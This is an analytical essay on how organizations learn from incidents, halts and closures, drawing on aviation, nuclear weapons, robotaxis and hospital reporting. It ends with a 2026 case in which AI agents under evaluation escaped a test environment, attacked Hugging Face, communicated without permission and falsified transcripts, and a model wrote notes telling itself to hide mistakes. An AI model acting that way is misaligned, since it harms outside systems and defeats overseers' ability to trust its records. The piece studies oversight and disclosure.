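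The space shuttle illustrates the difference. In October 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Three months later foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA then grounded its shuttles for more than two years, and the investigation board made 29 recommendations. NASA could have studied the fault thoroughly after the Atlantis launch, but it did so only after a disaster and a halt. Even then, Discovery shed a large piece of foam on the first flight after the halt, and NASA stopped flying shuttles for another year.

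The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal". A launch company cannot pretend that its rocket reached orbit, so its engineers have to look for the cause. Many AI incidents are easier to conceal, and a company whose agent misbehaves inside its own network may have more choice about whether to investigate.

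Another weakness of the formula when applied to incidents is that it treats experience as a single stock that shrinks smoothly. That is reasonable when thousands of welders know roughly the same things, but perhaps only one or two people know why a braking system has a particular delay. Suppose each engineer has a 4 percent chance of leaving in any month. After nine months, a fact that only one engineer knew has a 69 percent chance of still being known at the company. If three engineers knew it and they decide independently whether to leave, the chance is 97 percent. A company that halts a program can therefore protect a lot of knowledge cheaply by making sure that more than one person understands each critical part, as long as it doesn't dismiss all of those people at once.

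### What weapons designers could not write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) took the argument about lost expertise further than the economists did. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* draws on interviews with designers from the American weapons laboratories. Their computer simulations of explosions were approximations, so the designers had to judge when to trust them. They developed that judgment slowly, by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of real tests.

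The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that designers who had taken a weapon through to a test would retire or die. Their successors would then have to decide whether changes in aging weapons mattered, without having seen one of their own predictions fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody designed or tested nuclear weapons for long enough, the world could in a limited sense "uninvent" them, even with the documents still in the archives.

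MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence was partly historical. Some physicists on the wartime bomb project expected design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, they recounted in The Independent, advised Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Later programs also took years, even with good information. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, tested its first bomb in 1952. These delays are imperfect evidence because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

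Nobody has shown that the weapons knowledge disappeared. American laboratories kept certifying their weapons for decades after full tests stopped in 1992, using better simulations and laboratory experiments, at a cost of billions of dollars a year. That suggests an organization can keep difficult expertise alive through a long halt if it pays people to keep practicing. It is weaker evidence that the staff's judgment stayed as good, because they had no full tests to check it against.

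Like a weapons simulation, an AI company's logs can require someone who knows what the numbers mean and when they are misleading. An outsider reading Uber's data from the Tempe crash could have seen that the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, but not that it discarded her earlier positions each time.

Software, however, has an advantage over bombs, because a company can keep an exact copy for later engineers to run and read, with AI models to help them. They could probably have discovered the discarded positions without meeting anyone who worked on the program. Code reveals much less about the reasons for a design. It would have shown the braking delay in Uber's car, but not the worry about false alarms behind it. It also can't show which other solutions the team tried and rejected, so a new team may repeat those experiments if nobody recorded them.

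A physical product can be hard to recover even with some of the original people. When Polaroid's last film plant, in the Netherlands, prepared to close in 2008, the entrepreneur Florian Kaps bought it and kept the original machines and a small crew of experienced staff. According to the Financial Times, the new company still needed years to make high-quality color film again. Part of the problem was that suppliers had stopped making some of the chemicals, so the crew could not just repeat the old process. An AI team that returns to an old system may face a similar problem if the system depended on an outside company's model or map service that no longer exists.

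### What moves to other companies

Knowledge that a company loses may still be used elsewhere, as it was when Uber's engineers moved to Aurora and Waabi. The public does not lose a lesson when an engineer applies it at a rival company.

Some skills carry over to new work better than others. Lockheed built two versions of the L-1011 in the same plants, and Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the experience from one version carried over to the other. The first plane of the new version needed about 25 percent more labor than another plane of the old one would have. Benkard treats 70 percent as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft. A robotaxi engineer who moves to a company with different sensors and code probably also loses a good deal of detailed skill.

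A lesson from an incident can be much easier to pass on, because it may fit into a sentence. Any developer can understand that software should keep an object's earlier positions when it changes the object's label. Developers have to do some work to check whether their own code makes this mistake, but they don't need help from anyone who was at Uber. Uber's rivals found it harder to learn of the mistake in time.

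Evidence from shipyards on how much firms learn from one another is mixed. Argote and her colleagues found that yards that began building Liberty ships later started out more productive than the first yards had. Once in production, though, a yard did not appear to benefit from what the others were learning. If AI companies learn the same way, a rival's incident may influence the design of a new system much more than the operation of an existing one.

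Some airlines do better. In *Learning from Complexity*, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and smaller incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997. Specialist airlines had fewer later accidents when their own earlier errors had varied causes. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes push an airline to search more deeply, whereas a run of similar ones makes it easier to settle on a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot. Generalist airlines gained less from this variety and learned more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology.

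These findings give hope that the industry will learn even if the company at fault disappears, but airlines have help that AI companies mostly lack. Many airlines fly the same aircraft models, so a fault in one airline's plane is probably in another's. Government investigators publish the causes of accidents, and the aviation regulator can order every operator to make the same repair. Cruise's recall notice and Uber's long public file gave other developers comparable information, though neither came with an order to check their own cars.

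### Closures without a punitive halt

Two self-driving companies closed for lack of money, without having been suspended over a serious incident. Comparing them with companies that regulators punished gives a rough idea of how much knowledge an AI company loses because of the punishment and how much it would have lost in any closure. The aviation and shipbuilding examples don't allow that comparison.

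Argo AI had more than 2,000 employees when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted to driver-assistance systems. In March 2023 it announced a new subsidiary for this work, Latitude AI, with about 550 former Argo employees, roughly a quarter of Argo's staff. Argo's founders started another company, Stack AV, to develop self-driving trucks.

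Argo's closure was similar to what GM did with Cruise two years later, although no regulator had taken away Argo's permits. The similarity suggests that closure itself, more than punishment, broke up Cruise's team.

Starsky Robotics, a much smaller company, ran a truck with nobody in it on a Florida highway in 2019 while a remote operator stood by to take over. It failed to raise more money that autumn, sent most of its staff home, and announced its closure in March 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, then published a frank account of what had gone wrong, in which he wrote that the company had spent almost two years on safety engineering while investors showed more interest in new features. The account is one person's explanation of his own failure, and it gave other developers no logs or code. He may also have found it easier to write because nobody was prosecuting the company, since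 a founder's lawyers would probably advise him to say nothing after a fatal crash.

Neither company had to explain a serious injury when it closed, so the comparison cannot show whether evidence about an incident would have survived. It also leaves out commercial programs that were short of money but recovered, and a suspension could have ended one of those programs.

The shuttle program is unusual because it went through both a long halt and a closure. After Columbia, NASA kept the organization together and flew again. After the final landing in July 2011, it disbanded the team, and the United States relied on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts to the space station for nearly a decade. The Financial Times reports that NASA had to spend billions of dollars on contracts with SpaceX and Boeing to restore the capability, and a 2019 audit found the effort about two years behind schedule.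 The length of the gap overstates how much knowledge was lost, because NASA was buying new spacecraft rather than rebuilding the shuttle. Still, the country lost its ability to launch crews to the station when the program closed, after keeping it through a long halt.

A regulator's share of the blame for a closure depends on how much the suspension raised the chance of it. Nobody knows the real percentages for Cruise, but suppose an unprofitable program has a 30 percent chance of closing within two years, and a suspension raises that to 50 percent. The expected loss from the suspension is then a fifth of the knowledge that a closure would destroy, plus whatever the company loses while it waits.

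## Whether fear of punishment reduces reporting

Engineers who stay with a company through a halt may still keep quiet about what went wrong. Most research on this covers pilots, air traffic controllers and nurses. It clearly shows that many of them fear punishment, but there is much less evidence on how many incidents they fail to report because of it. Very few researchers have studied whether companies fail to report incidents for the same reason.

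An authority may punish an error no matter who discovers it, punish someone for reporting it, or punish concealment. A nurse is punished for reporting when she mentions a slip that nobody else noticed and her manager disciplines her for it. Punishing concealment should make people report more. Punishing errors discourages reporting only when people have a reasonable chance of escaping punishment by staying silent. For example, an air traffic controller who lets two planes come too close gains little by staying silent if both pilots saw it happen.

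### Denmark's 2001 aviation law

In the 1990s Danish pilots could report safety problems to the aviation regulator, but the law did not protect them from prosecution or the press. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the regulator to release the contents of reports. Christensen (2007), one of the regulator's directors, recalled in *Learning from Incidents* that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The drop is evidence about the effect of publicity, because Christensen mentions no change in penalties.

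Parliament then voted unanimously for a new system, which started in August 2001. A pilot or controller who reported an incident within 72 hours got immunity from prosecution and discipline for it. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists exceptions including accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. Breaching a reporter's confidentiality became an offense, and anyone who failed to report an incident could be fined.

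Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Most of the increase came from types of events that controllers had not reported before. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports of comparable events therefore roughly tripled, a much smaller rise than the 65-fold increase the totals suggest. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

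Even the pilots' figure may overstate the law's effect. If their reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until 2001, a rise of 75 percent would have brought them back to only 88 percent of the 1996 level. But the increase lasted beyond any initial burst of interest in the new system. The regulator received about 3,700 reports a year from all groups over the first five years.

Much else changed along with the penalties. Reporting, which had been voluntary, became compulsory. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, briefed its controllers on the system, let them file from any computer with access and set up a department that told them its findings. Christensen lists four influences on reporting: whether people see value in it, what they fear, whether they know the system and whether it is easy to use. The reform probably improved all four, so the figures can't show how much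 of the increase was due to immunity.

Denmark stopped punishing people for most honest errors and for reporting them, and began punishing concealment at the same time. Together, these changes may have encouraged reporting more than either would have alone. Pilots and controllers often witness the same event, and a controller kept immunity only by reporting it too, so anyone who stayed silent risked being exposed by the other's report. This approach could also work for AI incidents with an outside victim, such as a break-in, but not for errors that only the company can see.

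New Zealand's experience suggests that a duty to report isn't enough to ensure that people do. Its aviation regulator already required reports and could use them to prosecute people only in special circumstances. Yet it believed that many in the industry hesitated to report because the law still made carelessness an offense. GAIN Working Group E gives no counts to support this, so it is only the regulator's impression.

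### What nurses fear and what they report

Medicine has much larger surveys. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) cites a 2021 report that compiled survey answers from 191,977 staff at 320 American hospitals. More than 45 percent felt that their mistakes counted against them, and more than 59 percent worried that mistakes stayed in their personnel files. These answers mostly concern punishment for the error. Forty-nine percent thought that a report led to a write-up of the person instead of the problem, which comes closer to punishment for reporting. But the survey didn't check whether worried staff reported less, and staff who fear punishment can still file reports.

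People may fear how others will react more than they fear formal penalties, and legal immunity would do little to prevent embarrassment. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don't report medication errors, near misses* summarizes a review of 42 studies from 1990 to 2023, which found that the main influence on nurses' decisions about whether to report was how they expected superiors, colleagues and patients to react. Writing about aviation in *Drawing the Line*, the psychologist Patrick Hudson similarly lists fear of prosecution alongside fear of looking unprofessional and reluctance to bring unwelcome news to people in authority.

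*Critical Incident Disclosing Behaviors and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a 2019 survey of 288 nurses in Ethiopia, linked not reporting incidents to fear of administrative and legal penalties, but also to a lack of feedback. The nurses were more willing to report an error if someone had caught it before it affected the patient. This is encouraging for efforts to collect reports of near misses, although the nurses described their own behavior and may have made it sound better than it was.

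The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught gave researchers a chance to measure the effect of a severe punishment. In December 2017 Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave a patient named Charlene Murphey a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught had overridden the controls on an electronic drug cabinet and missed several warnings. She reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years of probation and lost her nursing license.

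Prosecutors charged Vaught over the error, but many nurses felt that she had suffered for reporting it. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022 for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024). The nurses thought the case might make colleagues delay reports, play down errors or blame someone else. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that no one would have noticed if they had kept quiet. The researchers recruited through posters and word of mouth, which may have attracted the nurses who were most upset, and they did not count reports. Fortune (2022) quoted a critical care specialist, Gabe Wardi, who had noticed "a sizeable percentage of nurses" changing how they practiced, but that is also an impression.

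In Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, executives at Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic said their staff were reporting more errors than before. At Hackensack, COVID-19 had eased, staff could file reports more easily from the patient-record system, and managers had begun to recognize one employee a month for a "good catch". These changes could have increased reporting even if the conviction had frightened people. Hospitals where reports fell would also have had little reason to tell a trade magazine. Vaught's conviction clearly frightened nurses, but there is still no good measurement of whether they reported less.

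Kentucky may offer a better test. In 2024, in response to Vaught's case, it gave health workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors. Researchers could compare reporting at its hospitals with reporting at hospitals in neighboring states, before and after the law. They would need to know how many errors occurred as well as how many errors staff reported.

Amy Edmondson encountered this problem in a study of drug errors at two teaching hospitals, which she described in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer errors. Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units by reading patient charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The units had between 2.3 and 23.7 recorded errors per 1,000 patient days, and those with better-rated nurse managers tended to have more.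 The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

Good managers were probably not causing errors. For errors known only because someone had volunteered them, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. For those that also turned up in the charts, it was 0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error had no link to leadership. A second researcher, who had not seen the figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking was close to the ranking by recorded errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

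Edmondson's study is better evidence about managers than about punishment in general. Only 55 percent of the staff returned the survey. Their answers on whether the unit held mistakes against them correlated more weakly with recorded errors (0.44), and the correlation was not statistically significant. The study covers everyday reactions to errors and reports, and no manager or legislature changed a penalty while it ran. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected.

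### Why 400 reports can mean success or failure

A hospital that receives 400 reports in a year has captured 40 percent of its incidents if 1,000 occurred, and 10 percent if 4,000 occurred. Changes over time can mislead in the same way. If reports rise to 600 after the hospital announces an amnesty, staff may be reporting a larger share of incidents, or more incidents may have occurred.

| | Incidents | Reports | Share reported |
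|---|---|---|---|
| Before the amnesty | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| After, if incidents stay level | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| After, if incidents double | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

In the last row, staff have become less likely to report each incident, although a chart of reports alone would look like a success.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to look for incidents without relying on anyone's willingness to report them. The search need not find every incident. If auditors read a random sample of patient records and find 100 incidents, they can check how many of those incidents staff had reported. If staff had reported 40, they probably report about 40 percent of all incidents, and 400 reports would mean about 1,000 incidents. If they had reported only 10, the total is probably closer to 4,000. The auditors must use the same definition of an incident as the staff. Their sample must also include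 undramatic incidents, because an audit that finds mainly dramatic ones will make reporting look better than it is.

Private pilots in Denmark filed 23 reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The regulator had started a safety campaign in autumn 2002. The campaign may have taught pilots to report incursions at first and to avoid them later, which is roughly how Christensen explains the decline. Another possible explanation is that pilots tired of filling in forms. Total reports to the regulator stayed high, which favors the first explanation, but that total also includes reports from other groups.

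The inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) compared hospitals' records of patient harm with its own independent count. It had identified cases of harm among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. It then asked hospitals whether their own systems contained these cases. Hospitals answered for 266 of them, and 49 percent were missing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The office could not tell whether another 16 percent had been captured, so the hospitals had captured between 35 and 51 percent.

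Fear may explain less of this gap than advocates of a just culture assume. In 46 percent of the missed cases, staff didn't think the event counted as harm, and in 18 percent the hospital didn't normally record such events. Staff might not admit to fear in a government survey, so these answers probably understate it. But people can't report an incident they don't recognize as one, however safe they feel. AI engineers may also fail to recognize an incident when an agent does something odd that breaks no written rule.

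An earlier federal audit, published in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86 percent of harm, so HHS OIG sees signs of improvement. The audits don't show why hospitals improved, and the newer one can't capture any effect of Vaught's conviction, because its patients left hospital more than three years before the conviction.

In a similar audit of an AI company's logs, outside reviewers would have to choose the sample themselves and know which records the company had deleted or never made. Reports from other people would help too. Wei and Heim describe an aviation database in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports on wildlife collisions and contributed to another 7 percent along with other sources. If an AI agent caused an incident, a customer or the owner of a computer it broke into might report it.

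### What hospitals learn from being sued

Lawsuits also bring in information from outside a hospital's reporting system. Schwartz's study of how hospitals use malpractice claims provides the strongest evidence against the idea that liability simply leads people to hide errors. She interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and safety, and sent a survey to more than 5,000 members of a national organization of risk managers. Of the 413 who replied, fewer than 5 percent said they never or rarely used information from lawsuits to improve safety. Claims could reveal unreported errors, and many similar claims could show that a department had a problem.

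Only about 8 percent of the people Schwartz surveyed answered, and those who cared about learning from lawsuits may have been the most likely to respond. Risk managers also had an interest in describing their hospitals as open. More fundamentally, Schwartz asked whether lawsuits were useful and did not compare reporting at hospitals that faced more and less liability. A lawsuit could reveal an error that a nurse had hidden for fear of a lawsuit, and the hospital would still count it as useful information. Her study therefore shows that hospitals can learn from lawsuits, but not how much information they lose because staff fear liability.

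Schwartz looked for research on that second effect and found no empirical studies showing that the threat of malpractice suits stops doctors from talking openly about errors. Doctors clearly underreport errors, but the studies she reviewed suggested that the threat of suits played little part in this. This weakens the case for sweeping limits on lawsuits. However, her finding concerns civil claims, which an insurer or employer often pays, and a nurse who has watched a colleague's criminal trial has more to fear.

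The hospitals in her study had become more open for reasons besides liability. Her interviewees credited laws requiring hospitals to tell patients about errors, evidence that disclosure and apology reduced legal risk, and confidentiality for internal discussions. Hospitals could still be sued over harm to patients, but staff had some protection when they talked about its causes.

Other institutions learn much less from being sued. In earlier research, Schwartz found that only a small fraction of police departments appeared to use lawsuits to improve their performance. An AI company that is sued could behave like hospitals or police departments. To learn from the lawsuits, it would probably need someone whose job is to study the claims, as hospitals have, and managers who want to know what that person finds.

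### Employees and companies

Schwartz studied punishment of institutions for harm, whereas most of the other evidence concerns individuals. In Vaught's case, the nurse was more candid than her employer, even though she had a career to lose. She told the hospital what she had done. Vanderbilt did not at first report the error to regulators as required, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (2026). The hospital also reached a settlement that stops the family from talking publicly about the death.

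The details entered the public record because prosecutors brought a criminal case. The two largest makers of drug cabinets have also changed their machines since Murphey's death. One began requiring users, as standard, to type five letters of a drug's name to search for it, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The other added the same feature in 2020, before the trial, but left it optional for hospitals. Supporters of deterrence can fairly say that the prosecution brought out information, but it punished the person who had spoken up. A penalty for concealment would have applied to the hospital, for its failure to report.

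Vanderbilt is not the only hospital that failed to report harm to outside authorities. A companion study by HHS OIG, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined 94 cases of harm that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to outside authorities, and they reported 5. The sample of 15 is small, and the figures alone don't show whether the hospitals were afraid, careless or confused about the rules. But staff had already recorded the harm in these cases, so a promise not to punish them would have made no difference to whether the hospitals reported it.

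Regulators often learn of an AI incident only if an employee tells the company and the company then decides to tell them. If employees disclosed half of all incidents and companies passed on a third of those, the regulator would learn of one in six. If employees disclosed every incident, the regulator would still learn of only one in three. At Cruise, many employees already knew about the dragging when the company briefed regulators without mentioning it.

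Companies probably also fear different things than nurses do. A nurse may have to decide within hours, while badly shaken, whether to admit a mistake that could end her career. A company's managers and lawyers can take advice and weigh the harm from disclosure against the chance that someone finds out. Most of them didn't make the error, so they have less reason to be ashamed of it. They would therefore probably respond less than a nurse to a sympathetic culture, and more to the size of the penalty for concealment and the risk of discovery. The data-breach laws that Wei and Heim describe are consistent with this, because companies stayed silent where an exemption let them, but the hospital studies don't test it.

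Lawmakers have so far put the duty to report AI incidents mainly on companies. When Wei and Heim surveyed these duties in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, and both placed them on the companies that provide it. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's misbehaving agents also comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Denmark's results are therefore a better guide to how immunity would affect reporting by individual engineers than by their employers. The distinction matters less at a small startup, where the founder who made the mistake may also decide whether to report it.

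## Disclosure and legal action after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI then halted some of its training twice, but nobody closed any of its programs. The company spent the rest of the year deciding how much to admit about its own failures while state attorneys general demanded its documents. The case is therefore mainly about a company's candor, which the studies of pilots and nurses hardly cover.

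| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that the agents were its own |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the nonprofit METR publishes an independent investigation |
| Mid-September | OpenAI describes six more cases and sets itself deadlines of six and twelve business days for future ones |
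| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues |

### Five days to an admission

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as a swarm of AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about suspicious activity on its network led OpenAI to start an investigation. On July 20, the two companies compared evidence and realized they were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI admitted its part a day later.

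OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, but it had little to gain from staying silent. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, so Hugging Face would probably have identified the company anyway.

The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the earlier warnings that the technical report described five weeks later. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the evaluation that later led to the attack, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. The responders took it offline and made repairs, and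 the evaluations resumed on July 7, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The company may not have connected them by July 21, because the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI does not seem to have published the signals in response to a subpoena. On July 24, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's promise of a technical report, at a time when executives across the industry were demanding details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions. Alabama issued its subpoena over the attack almost a month later.

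OpenAI's early statements also made the problem seem limited. On July 28 it said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed passwords or access keys on other services. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the start of October the company had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity. Some of those alerts may have concerned trivial events, and OpenAI was still searching its records in July. An early statement like this can be honest and still mislead people who take it as a final count.

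### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they analyzed about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine researchers. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

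The extra visits made the evidence more complete. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much larger one.

But OpenAI set many of the terms. It chose which dates METR could examine, and those dates excluded the warnings in May. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't confirm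 OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

METR also acknowledged in a footnote that its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator who needs a company's invitation has a reason to go easy on the company, even when nobody asks for leniency. The NTSB did not need Uber's permission to investigate the Tempe crash, and it would not lose access to the next crash by annoying the company.

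Unlike Uber's investigators, METR had to work from records that the agents under investigation had tried to falsify. It estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified passages. All the examples it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out tampering it had missed. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. This released OpenAI model had played a minor part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

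### What the pauses left in place

OpenAI's two halts were voluntary and affected only part of its work. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

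The attack was only part of the reason for OpenAI's new safeguards, which the company told reporters were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had also decided that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level.

The second pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause began on September 20 because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

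During the August pause, OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. It also prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects into more secure environments, while many other projects stayed paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A closure would have dispersed these people. Cruise's lawyers failed to interview several witnesses because layoffs came first, whereas METR could question OpenAI's researchers within weeks of the attack and found them forthcoming.

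Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures from OpenAI, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. No public evidence shows that the pause caused them to leave. A company can lose safety expertise without any halt, and OpenAI may have lost some when it needed people who knew the history of its safeguards.

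OpenAI was stricter with the research model behind most of the attack. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It kept the weights but encrypted them. METR therefore couldn't question the model or rerun the incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This is still much better for learning than deletion, because OpenAI can decrypt the weights later.

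A full rerun would also need the old test environment, and OpenAI rebuilt much of that to remove the agents' access. Responders first preserved the storage of the system that the agents had compromised by early July, and on July 20 they copied the agents' messages. Anything nobody copied before the rebuild is probably gone. OpenAI had a good reason to hurry, because the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters the day before.

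OpenAI could still test newer monitoring software on the saved transcripts, and it concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this test is weak evidence of how the software would perform in unfamiliar cases, because OpenAI had tuned it with hindsight.

### Nineteen, 27 and more than 80

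In September OpenAI described six more cases of its models misbehaving, the earliest from nearly a year before. It also promised to publish incidents within six business days of their being "ready for disclosure", or within twelve if they needed a closer look. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, adds that complicated cases, particularly ones involving other organizations, would take longer. OpenAI decides when a case is ready, so it decides when the six days begin. The cases that would take longer include many of the incidents outsiders most need to hear about, those in which an agent enters somebody else's system.

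By the time California sued in November, three totals were in circulation.

| Total | Date | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | October 16 | Cases of misbehavior that OpenAI had published | Fortune, from OpenAI's disclosures |
| 27 | November 16 | Losses of control that OpenAI had published | California |
| More than 80 | November 16 | Losses of control during testing | OpenAI, in its dealings with California |

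Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets the last two figures side by side, which suggests that OpenAI had published 27 of more than 80 similar incidents, or about a third. But there is no public list of the 80, and the two totals may use different definitions. OpenAI's framework covers misaligned behavior in general. In one of its September cases, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling its future selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data, which is alarming but involved no escape from a test environment. In another, an unreleased model uploaded files to the public internet without permission, which is much closer to a loss of control.

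How much a "case" covers also varies. OpenAI found the notes about hiding mistakes in roughly 2 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries and published them as a single case. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents in several test runs, so someone could count it as one case or many. OpenAI warned that its six September cases were examples and did not measure how often its models misbehave.

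These differences could make OpenAI look either better or worse. If 10 of the 27 published cases involved no loss of control, OpenAI would have disclosed 17 of about 80 incidents, or roughly a fifth. If several published cases each covered three or four of the incidents on California's list, it would have disclosed well over a third. Some of the remaining incidents may also have been minor, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. The gap is a good reason to demand the full list, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI was hiding.

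### Open in public, guarded with California

California had already opened a formal investigation of the attack when it served the subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Six weeks later, the state alleged that OpenAI had thwarted the investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. California says OpenAI handed over only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outside parties.

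OpenAI responded that it has been transparent. Boone reported that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical report, METR's investigation and the new disclosure framework. The company also said it had notified affected organizations, according to Smalley. It complained that California had singled it out, and promised to keep working with the attorney general's office.

Both accounts could be largely true, because they concern different audiences. OpenAI chose which cases to publish and how to describe them. A complete list would let California choose which ones to emphasize in court, so OpenAI's lawyers would want to narrow the request. Narrowing it may be ordinary legal caution, but it leaves investigators with only the incidents the company selected.

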